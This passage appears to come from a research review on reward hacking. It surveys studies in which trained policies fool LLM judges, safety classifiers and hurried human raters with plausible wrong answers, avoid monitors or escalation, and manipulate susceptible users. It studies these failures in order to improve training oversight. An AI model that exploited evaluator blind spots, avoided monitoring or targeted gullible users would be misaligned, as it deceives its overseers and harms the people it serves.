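GPT-4o was consistently wrong about these answers. It graded each of the trained policy's answers five times and gave 95–97% of them the same grade every time, so repeated sampling would have exposed few of its mistakes. Su later switched to a much shorter judging prompt, trained many more models and saw no further reward hacking. None of the other 15 runs had shown it either, although 11 of them also used GPT-4o's verdicts, alone or mixed with other rewards, so a flawed judge wasn't enough by itself to produce exploitation.

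### Fluent wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, planted no weakness for the policies to find. The policies mostly fooled their judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which are harder to notice than degenerate strings or heavy formatting. The experiment trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school arithmetic in 12 pairings with eight judges. The judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer. The reward came from how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No", rescaled so that before training it matched the probability that an answer was correct.

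The judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 policy-judge pairings where Wang recorded it. With the smaller policy and a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than four percentage points at any check. With the weakest judges, the smaller policy's accuracy fell below 10%.

Wang then replaced the judge with an answer key and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judge had caused its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from chance, and may have been unable to learn much in so short a run.

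Wang read 220 of the accepted answers that the automatic check had marked wrong. In 127, the first error was in the setup, such as a missing step. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity. One solution is right until the end, where the policy adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31. The 7-billion-parameter judge gave this solution 0.82.

These errors didn't have to be planted, partly because the smaller policy was already producing many wrong answers that the judge would accept. At the start, about three-quarters of its sampled answers were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 27% of wrong answers, so about 13 of the 64 answers in each training step were wrong but would be accepted. The comparison with the bracket experiments is loose, because these 13 contain many different errors, but a policy that often makes plausible mistakes doesn't have to find a rare one by chance.

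The scores give partial evidence of how unsure the judges were. Wang drew one accepted wrong answer at random from each pairing. These answers scored between 0.29 and 0.88, with half between 0.45 and 0.56, which at face value suggests that the judges were often unsure. However, the scores had been rescaled to correct for overconfidence. One unit of the 7-billion-parameter judge's raw log-odds was worth only about 0.11 units in the log-odds that an answer was correct, so a middling score may correspond to a firm raw "Yes".

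Training also raised the scores. Before training, the smaller policy's two wrong answers to a problem about city populations scored 0.15 and 0.32. After 22 steps, its new wrong answer to the same problem scored 0.68.

A second judge would have caught many of these errors. Answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter judge were hardly more likely than before training to fool a Llama judge, though answers that fooled larger Qwen judges did so somewhat more often. The policy in Zhou's experiments made errors that fooled a wider range of judges. After training, it gave 255 wrong answers that judges from three model families all accepted, where they had not all accepted its earlier answers. In 117 of those cases, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer. When Zhou required all three judges to accept an answer during training, the policy learned to satisfy all of them. They unanimously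 accepted 73% of its wrong answers, up from 41%, and its accuracy didn't change.

### Judge strength and the policy–judge gap

A policy might exploit a judge because the judge is weak, or because the policy is more capable than the judge. The difference matters if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy started slightly below the judge in accuracy and soon overtook it. The reward then kept rising while the policy's accuracy and the correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness both fell. The policy exploited a still weaker judge faster, but weakening the judge also widens the gap between judge and policy, so this result fits both explanations.

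The reward was the share of eight separate verdicts that accepted the answer. A higher reward therefore means that answers were accepted more consistently overall, but the correlation doesn't show whether the eight verdicts on wrong answers were split or unanimous.

In their proposed remedy, the same policy also plays a critic that argues against each answer before the judge decides. This kept the judge reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Without a word limit, however, the critic's arguments grew long and won almost every time by exploiting the judge's bias toward length.

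Wang's pairing of judges with policies was meant to separate the effect of the judge's strength from the effect of the gap between judge and policy. Strength was the judge's probability, before training, of scoring a correct answer above a wrong one, and the gap compared this probability with the policy's accuracy. Stronger judges ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the gap was only −0.30, which is compatible with no relationship.

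Two comparisons chosen in advance were also evidence against the idea that the gap between policy and judge determines how quickly the policy fools the judge. One compared a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge to a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge. The first pair had the larger gap in the judge's favour, so its policy should have taken at least as long to fool the judge, but it did so 3.5 times sooner.

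Still, 12 pairings are too few to tell the explanations apart statistically, especially since the pairings share judges and policies. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so Wang hardly tested the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied. Judges of similar size also gave different results across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training raised the rate of false acceptances by 37% of the maximum possible increase with Qwen, 67% with Llama and 85% with OLMo.

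A strong judge may also accept wrong answers to problems it can solve. Zhou's Qwen3-4B judge could solve 93% of the arithmetic problems on its own, but it still accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers when told to recompute them. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters easier to exploit.

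### Late collapse when confidence is the reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used the judge's confidence as the reward. The judge reads a solution and a question such as "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to "Yes". A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of −0.69, 0.9 gives −0.11 and 0.99 gives −0.01. The policy therefore gets a higher reward when the judge accepts its solution confidently than when the judge accepts it with doubt. Unlike the policies that Yue and Vance trained, it is not rewarded for abstaining.

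At first, rewarding Qwen3-4B according to its own judgments of its solutions to school arithmetic worked about as well as using an answer key, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%. But when Rentschler and Roberts continued training far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times and using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

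The reward measures the judge's confidence, so its rise as accuracy fell means the judge had become confidently wrong. This may be partly because the judge shared its weights with the policy, so training changed both. But accuracy also peaked and then declined with two fixed judges, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, so changes in the judge can't be the whole explanation.

Averaging the log-probabilities of four judges made the reward smoother but did not stop accuracy from collapsing. If one of the four gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01, the average falls by about 1.15, so this reward already heavily penalises a low score from one judge. But the policy found formulaic solutions that most of the judges rated highly.

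Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by including the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when they did this for 10% of problems and slipped only slightly when they did it for 1%, or about one problem in each batch of 96.

The logarithm may help explain why so few are enough. Suppose a judge without the true answer assigns formulaic wrong solutions probabilities between 0.95 and 0.99. Their rewards then differ by at most 0.04. If a judge given the true answer assigns 0.99 to a correct solution and 0.001 to a wrong one, the rewards differ by 6.9, about 170 times as much. Rentschler and Roberts don't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the full difference enters the update.

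### Judging errors and gaps in the rubric

For open-ended questions, a judge may grade against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. A policy can then gain undeserved reward if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

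Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Three frontier models graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

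Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, showed almost the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter policy. This is further evidence that a judge's accuracy matters more than the policy's capability, at least within this range of sizes.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the judge failed in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related point or a match on the general topic. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors. Training made existing kinds of error more frequent but didn't uncover new ones.

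The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on each criterion, so the study didn't measure their confidence. It counted a verdict as an error only when three other models unanimously rejected it, so disagreement with a stronger panel would expose every counted error. The count leaves out errors that the panel shares.

The gaps in the rubrics remained even with the better judge. One policy was trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Frontier models that used the rubric preferred this policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

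About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to criteria that checked facts or penalised unwanted content. The policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Even if a judge is right and certain about every criterion, the worse answer can get a higher total score, so measuring the judge's uncertainty can't reveal this problem.

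### A blind spot that safety judges share

The most direct measurements of a judge's confidence come from safety training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability p that a response is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. Escalation sends responses with a confidence below 0.93 to a stronger judge, so the stronger judge does not check harmful responses that Jev confidently passes.

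Among human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, missed 15 and 16 of those 30, respectively. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, Llama-Guard-3 would have missed only about three of them.

Lee and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen policies with a reward of 1 − p on harmful prompts and used another safety model, Qwen3Guard, to find the remaining harm. In the main Llama run, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Such responses became less common in all 11 runs with this reward, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. But they usually made up a growing share of the remaining harm, because the harm that Jev detected fell faster during training. The policies were producing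 less harm in Jev's blind spot than before, although the share alone would suggest that they were moving into it.

A pass-or-fail reward reversed this result. When responses with p below 0.5 received a reward of 1 and all others received 0, confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. The judge and its blind spot were the same, but a response that barely passed now received the same reward as one that Jev rated almost certainly safe. Among the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts, 92% had identical rewards, which gave the policy nothing to learn from, compared with 70–75% under the probability reward. Lee and colleagues didn't establish whether this caused the rise.

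Human checks suggest that these figures overstate the harm. Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the end of two Llama runs that used the probability reward. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed but Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". The annotators often disagreed, and they never both considered a confidently passed response harmful. Part of the blind spot may therefore consist of borderline cases.

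Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed had a final human label of "harmful". GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge used for escalation, caught none of them, and two frontier models caught only one. The sample is small, but it suggests that escalating more responses would help little, because the next judge would pass most of the same ones.

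## When policies learn to avoid what the evaluator doubts

Sending doubtful outputs to a better judge changes what those outputs earn, and so changes what training reinforces. Suppose honest work on a hard problem earns 0.5 on average, and the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer then earns 0.6 on average, and training favours it. Now suppose the judge is visibly unsure about these answers, and an accurate checker examines each one with probability a. If a caught error earns 0, the wrong answer is worth 0.6(1 − a), which falls to 0.5 at a = 1/6. If a caught error costs 1, the wrong answer is worth 0.6(1 − a) − a, and exploitation stops paying at a = 1/16. In general, the break-even rate is

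a = (v − h) / (v + c),

where v is the judge's acceptance rate for the error, h is the reward for honest work and c is the cost of getting caught.

The catch is that the judge may also accept some wrong answers without any doubt. Suppose it accepts these 60% of the time too, and none of them ever reaches the checker:

| | No checks | a = 1/6, caught error earns 0 | a = 1/16, caught error costs 1 | Every doubtful answer checked, caught error earns 0 |
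|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest work** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Doubtful error** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Confident error** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Without checks, both kinds of error earn the same reward. Any amount of checking limited to answers the evaluator doubts makes the confident error the better choice, and never makes it worse than honest work. Checking one in six of *all* answers at random would lower the average reward for both errors to 0.5, but only if the checker recognises confident errors as errors. The policy can learn to prefer confident errors only if it sometimes produces them.

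### When an agent stays unmonitored

In the calculation, the policy affects whether a check happens only through the kind of answer it gives. A *monitored decision process* covers cases where an agent's actions can switch observation on or off. It adds a second process, the monitor, to a Markov decision process. The environment generates a true reward at every step, but the monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward or a blank, and using the monitor can incur a penalty. The agent's goal is to maximise true reward, including rewards it never sees, minus any monitoring penalties.

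Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe a corridor with a small coin near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only after pushing a button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button, but the agent has to push it at some point to learn this. Many exploration methods fail here because they assume that anything untested is valuable. An agent using one of them takes the nearer coin without seeing its value, so it has no evidence to lower its estimate and takes the same coin again.

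Whether an agent learns to avoid monitoring depends partly on how training handles unobserved rewards. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, trained agents to water plants in a simulated room. An agent earned a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 0.2 for each step with monitoring. When a reward model trained on the monitored steps predicted the missing rewards, the agent quickly stopped requesting monitoring. When the experimenters counted every unobserved reward as zero, the agent requested monitoring all the time. When they discarded the unmonitored steps, it requested monitoring only while watering.

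Once the reward model could predict the value of watering, the first agent had an incentive to keep the monitor off, because watering a dry plant was worth 1 with the monitor off and 0.8 with it on. Its network received the monitor's state as an input, but the agent watered the plants correctly, so it had no misbehavior to conceal. Removing the penalty for monitoring would remove the incentive, and rewarding the agent for monitored steps would reverse it.

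Staying unmonitored is harmful when the predicted rewards are wrong. In another version, the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The agent watered ordinary plants about equally well in both halves. But when the experimenters put cacti in the right half, with a penalty of 1 for watering one, the agent watered them too, because it had never seen that penalty on a monitored step.

A cautious design can prevent this kind of mistake. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never managed to observe. In their example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to something the agent can never see, which may be a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. After enough attempts, the agent chooses the gold, even if the third path holds the treasure.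 This pessimism could also make the agent give up on rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a second exploration routine keeps it looking for them.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling tried a milder form of caution, using 500 reward models and optimising against the worst of ten drawn at random. The agent then watered one unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often, and watered familiar plants somewhat more. Neither design would keep the monitor on, though, because a cautious agent that has learned what the large coin is worth can still take it with the monitor off.

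### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

The plant-watering agent avoided the monitor because monitoring carried a penalty. A strict judge can similarly penalize answering certain questions. Yue and Vance studied this in 814 training runs with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policies answered short factual questions or said "I don't know", which always earned half a point. Each policy trained on 750 questions for 120 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty, and was then tested on about 750 others. The graders included an answer key, five open judges of similar size to the policies, stronger judges, and artificial graders with errors that the experimenters inserted by hand.

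The policies never learned to abstain when the judge was lenient, so Yue and Vance raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers. On PopQA, the question collection used for the main results, about 83% of Llama's answers were right. A judge that accepts 35% of them must therefore reject at least 58% of the right ones, even if it can tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Which right answers it rejects then depends on small differences in its confidence. In this setting, the judges accepted 13–45% of the policies' right answers about the capitals of former states, and 54–92% of those about present-day states.

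Llama correctly answered twelve training questions about the capitals of former states, but the strict Qwen3.5-9B judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including those of the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and South Vietnam. It still answered almost every question about the capitals of 65 present-day countries.

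To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts copied from a judge and changed only the entries for those twelve answers. The strict list came from a Mistral judge, and the lenient one came from the Qwen judge with its threshold set to accept as many answers as the answer key did.

| Grader | Former-state answers rejected, of 12 | Known capitals Llama refused | Known capitals Qwen refused |
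|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 31% | 15% |
| Strict | 4 | 85% | 41% |
| Strict | 8 | 91% | 81% |
| Strict | 12 | 97% | 76% |
| Lenient | 0 | 5% | – |
| Lenient | 12 | 90% | – |

The lenient pair gives clearer evidence. Each figure averages three runs, and every run in which the grader rejected the twelve answers lost far more of the category than any run in which it accepted them. Under the strict grader, one of the two Llama runs refused 54% of the capitals even though the grader rejected none of the twelve, so strictness alone can cause some of the loss.

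A rough calculation suggests why four rejections could be enough. The training set had 17 questions about former state capitals, and Llama got five wrong. If the grader rejects those five and four of the correct answers, it accepts 8 of 17, so answering earns an average of 0.47 points. Saying "I don't know" earns 0.5, so a policy that treats all 17 as one kind of question does better by refusing them all. Results with live judges fit this pattern only loosely, as judges that rejected four to six of the 12 correct answers removed from 5% to 65% of the category.

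The same reasoning may explain why the policies separated the two categories more sharply than their judges did. Of the capitals that Llama got right, a strict OLMo judge rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The Llama policies trained with this judge refused 89% and 5%, respectively. Answering earned an average of less than half a point for former states and slightly more than half a point for present-day ones, and the policies learned to refuse most of the former and answer most of the latter. Across four strict judges, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

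Combining judges didn't help. A majority vote of five judges, tuned to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. Qwen then refused to answer for 85% of the capitals it had known, and Llama for 95%. The judges tended to reject the same right answers. On PopQA, when one of four judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also did 76–88% of the time.

The policies could still name most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused to name, and Qwen for 90% of those it had refused.

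### Why doubt about a category spread

A trained policy answers new questions without the judge present, so it can use only features it can detect in the question or in its own answer. For example, it can detect that a question asks for the capital of a former state, but it can only memorise that the judge happened to accept a particular wrong answer.

Yue and Vance tested this with a grader whose mistakes followed no visible pattern. It accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by an arbitrary code computed from the question and the answer. After the policies trained against it, the grader accepted 83–85% of their wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of their wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. Other graders wrongly rejected right answers. About 4% of the effect carried over to new questions when these rejections fell on a random half of the questions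 of every kind, compared with 77–87% when they fell mainly on eight recognisable kinds of question. The effect of rewarding long answers also carried over, since a policy can write at length about anything.

Correct verdicts on single answers carried over to new questions no better than mistaken ones. Training with the answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with a grader that had no access to the correct answers. That grader rewarded the policy for repeating any answer it had given in at least 20 of 32 samples taken before training, and for abstaining if there was no such answer. Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, its policies scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with the answer key. They refused only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals. In one combination, the untrained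 model was so overconfident that the method needed a stricter agreement threshold.

### Why the usual measures missed it

Accuracy and abstention rates are calculated over all questions, and few of those are about former states. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about a former-state capital that Llama could name. Refusing all 11 would raise the abstention rate by 1.5 percentage points and lower the reward by about 0.7 points out of 100. In the lenient experiment with hand-set verdicts, the policies that stopped answering former-state questions abstained slightly less overall than those that kept answering them, on 6% of questions compared with 8%.

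Training with strict judges mostly changed which questions the policies refused. Per 100 new questions, these policies refused 25.5 whose answers they knew. Policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate, but those refusals were less concentrated in certain categories. Even at settings a developer might reasonably choose, policies began refusing questions whose answers they knew. When Llama was trained with a live Qwen or Mistral judge at the lenient threshold, it earned nearly the same true reward as at the judge's default threshold and gave about a third as many wrong answers. But it refused 42% of the questions about capitals of former states with Qwen and 38% with Mistral, though individual runs varied widely.

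Breaking refusals down by kind of question showed a second loss. Yue and Vance noticed that the strict judges often rejected right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", then tested the trained policies on 2,569 new questions. The policies trained with strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly almost every time before training. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

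### Avoidance without reasoning about the judge

The refusals depend on features of the input, and the policy doesn't need to represent a judge to produce them. A fixed list of verdicts produced the same refusals as a live judge. The policies also had to answer in a few words, which left no room for written reasoning about who was grading them.

The refusals largely followed uncertainty that the policies already had. Yue and Vance trained a simple classifier on the untrained model's internal state, without showing it any judge's verdicts. Given one question that a trained policy would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier correctly told them apart 90% of the time. A classifier trained on the judge's verdicts was right 93% of the time. None of the experiments changed what a policy believed about its judge, so they can't rule out deliberate avoidance, but they provide no evidence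 for it.

The judge's doubt was often slight. In the strictest setting, three of the four judges rejected some answers to which they gave a 0.97 or higher probability of being right. Of the right answers to trivia questions that the Qwen judge rejected, 81% from one policy and 67% from the other were to questions it could answer itself. The policies were avoiding questions on which the judge was less confident than elsewhere, but it may still have rated the answer very likely to be right.

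The effect may be narrower than the results with capitals suggest. It was weaker in three smaller models. Yue and Vance also looked for it in harmful and harmless open-ended requests, but the judges' mistaken rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster in categories. With nothing to test, they trained no policies on that task.

### Policies trained under escalation

The opening calculation predicts that escalation will push a policy out of the region where the judge is unsure, and possibly into one where the judge is confident but wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this most directly by training some of their policies with escalation from Jev, the safety judge, to GPT-4o-mini.

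The policy had a strong incentive to avoid responses that Jev was unsure about. A response that Jev confidently passed earned at least 0.93, whether or not it was harmful. When Jev was unsure, GPT-4o-mini set the reward to 1 or 0. In a human-labelled sample of such responses from other runs, GPT-4o-mini flagged 7 of the 9 harmful responses, but also 58% of the harmless ones. A harmless response that Jev was unsure about would therefore have earned about 0.42 on average.

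The table shows the percentage of all responses to harmful prompts that were harmful and that Jev confidently passed, early and late in training. Qwen3Guard again identified the harmful responses, and each cell gives results from two runs.

| Reward on harmful prompts | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability only | 1.48 → 0.54; 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.62 → 1.19; 1.14 → 0.45 |
| Doubtful responses escalated | 1.58 → 2.59; 1.65 → 2.27 | 1.46 → 0.80; 1.29 → 1.25 |
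| All responses sent to GPT-4o-mini | 1.67 → 2.71; 2.17 → 2.60 | 1.58 → 1.45; 1.74 → 1.51 |

With escalation, confidently passed harm rose in both Llama runs, as the calculation predicts, but fell in both Qwen runs. None of the four changes was statistically significant. Llama also showed similar rises when GPT-4o-mini judged every response (last row), which left no unchecked region for a policy to move into. This also weakens the case for evasion, because GPT-4o-mini's pass-or-fail verdicts may have caused the rise in both cases.

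Escalation had a clearer effect on Llama's caution. The Llama policies trained with escalation refused 50% and 39% of a set of safe prompts that look harmful, compared with 26% and 16% without it. That would fit a policy learning to avoid borderline responses, but the Qwen runs showed no consistent difference.

One of Lee and colleagues' runs without escalation is a better example of a policy moving toward confident errors. The judge was the open classifier WildGuard. Harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of responses to harmful prompts, according to labels from a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b. Most of these responses began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard missed nearly all of them, and no human checked the labels. In a second run, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant.

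*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* allows an indirect check on whether policies learn to avoid escalation. Some of its runs sent pairs of answers to a stronger judge when their uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Others counted the pairs above the same threshold but sent the judge an equal number chosen at random. If policies had learned to avoid escalation, the targeted runs should have produced fewer uncertain pairs. At three thresholds, the targeted runs produced 7,668, 10,522 and 21,363 uncertain pairs, and the random runs produced 7,523, 10,854 and 20,474. The differences are at most about 4%, and the targeted runs had fewer uncertain pairs at only one threshold, so the results show no sign of avoidance. But training made only one pass through about 19,000 prompts, and the stronger judge's verdict could help an answer as easily as hurt it, so training gave these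 policies little incentive to avoid escalation.

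## Experiments with human evaluators

Reward models and language-model judges stand in for human raters, who have weaknesses of their own. A rater may have only a few minutes per answer, see only part of what a model did, or be unable to follow a long argument. A policy that exploits these limits will also pass the human spot checks that developers use to catch errors in their automatic evaluators.

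### Raters with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether training on stand-ins for human judgement makes a policy better at misleading people. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a policy of the same size wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

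Rewards during training were computed automatically, without human ratings. For the question task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study wrote only two or three simple tests per program. This reward's correlation with a human rater's verdicts was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 correlation between two raters' verdicts.

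For 250 problems per task, human raters then evaluated the policies' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing. For the question-answering task, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. All raters stated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

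| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. Error rates rose for 71–90% of individual raters, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible raters can't explain the results. The raters didn't make less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

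Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. After training, they were more consistent and cited plausible but invented evidence. The policy's wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The policy's program for the same problem before training passed 58% of the full set, but it was clearly organised and its error was easy to find.

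As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward and had raters judge 160 of the same problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The increase in misleading outputs therefore came mainly from those rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Doubt or mistaken confidence?

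On the questions, training led raters to mark more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence. On the programs, most of the increase in wrong programs accepted came from those that raters accepted with 75% confidence, so they approved them despite some doubt.

The payments complicate this evidence because Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged raters from answering "unsure". For programs, a verdict at 100% confidence paid $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. A verdict at 75% paid $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" always paid $2. A rater with probability p of being right could therefore expect 1 + 8p dollars at 100% confidence and 2 + 2p at 75%. Full confidence paid best on average whenever p was above 1/6, so even a rater who was guessing should have claimed to be certain. Raters who chose 75% gave up expected earnings, which suggests that their reservations were real.

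The control gives better evidence that raters would admit doubt. The question-answering policy trained on the true reward learned to pick right answers but not to explain them well, so raters often chose "unsure". Rewarding persuasive arguments removed doubt that might have warned the raters.

### A disputed training set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that flaws in the training code caused much of this effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before they reached the policy. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened passages. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy usually lacked the information to find the right answer and the reward model lacked the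 information to check it, so training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to a newer language model, and had the policy explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they went back to the cut passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell during training. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only reason accuracy fell in the original run.

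This replication covered only one of the three set-ups and had no human raters. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. In the programming task, the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

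Wen's team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a LessWrong version of the critique. They said that truncation is common outside the largest AI companies, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people without time to check it. The experiment is defensible, but it differs from the standard training that the original paper described. The human ratings remain good evidence that a policy can learn to mislead hurried raters when its reward model lacks the information needed to check the facts, but they are much weaker evidence that it will do so when the policy and reward model both have that information.

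### Learning which users are easy to please

Wen and colleagues' policies had no information about who would rate them, but a chatbot trained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gets some information about each user from the conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this setting in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate the users. Their main policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training.

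In one setting, simulated users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users rewarded encouragement to give in, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Each conversation included background about the user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the policy learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

The rarity of susceptible users gives little protection because the reward depends on the context. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and each user gives 1 point for the response they like and 0 for the other. A policy that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98, and one that tells the groups apart averages 1. The averages are close, but in every conversation with a susceptible user, the harmful response earns the full point. Yue and Vance's policies lost a small category of questions for a similar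 reason, since a feature of the input indicated how the evaluator would respond.

The policy therefore learned to identify weak evaluators by using visible cues to predict their approval. It didn't need the idea of gullibility, because the result held even when the background never described the susceptible users as gullible. These users reliably approved of the harmful advice, so the policy wasn't seeking out evaluators who were unsure.

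Williams and colleagues also asked a trained policy to reason in a private scratchpad before it replied. Its reasoning differed when the same user was given different character traits, and it often presented manipulation as being for the user's own good. This is some evidence of deliberate steering, but the policy had been trained without a scratchpad, and it may have been justifying a learned habit. The simulations also assume that some users reward harmful responses, so they don't show how common such users are.

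Testing across all users can easily miss this behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the policy scored the same on standard tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training. Paid raters are harder to target because a policy usually has no information about the individual who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common across the pool. Raters who chat with the model are an exception because they reveal cues about themselves, as users do.

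### Raters who see only part of the work

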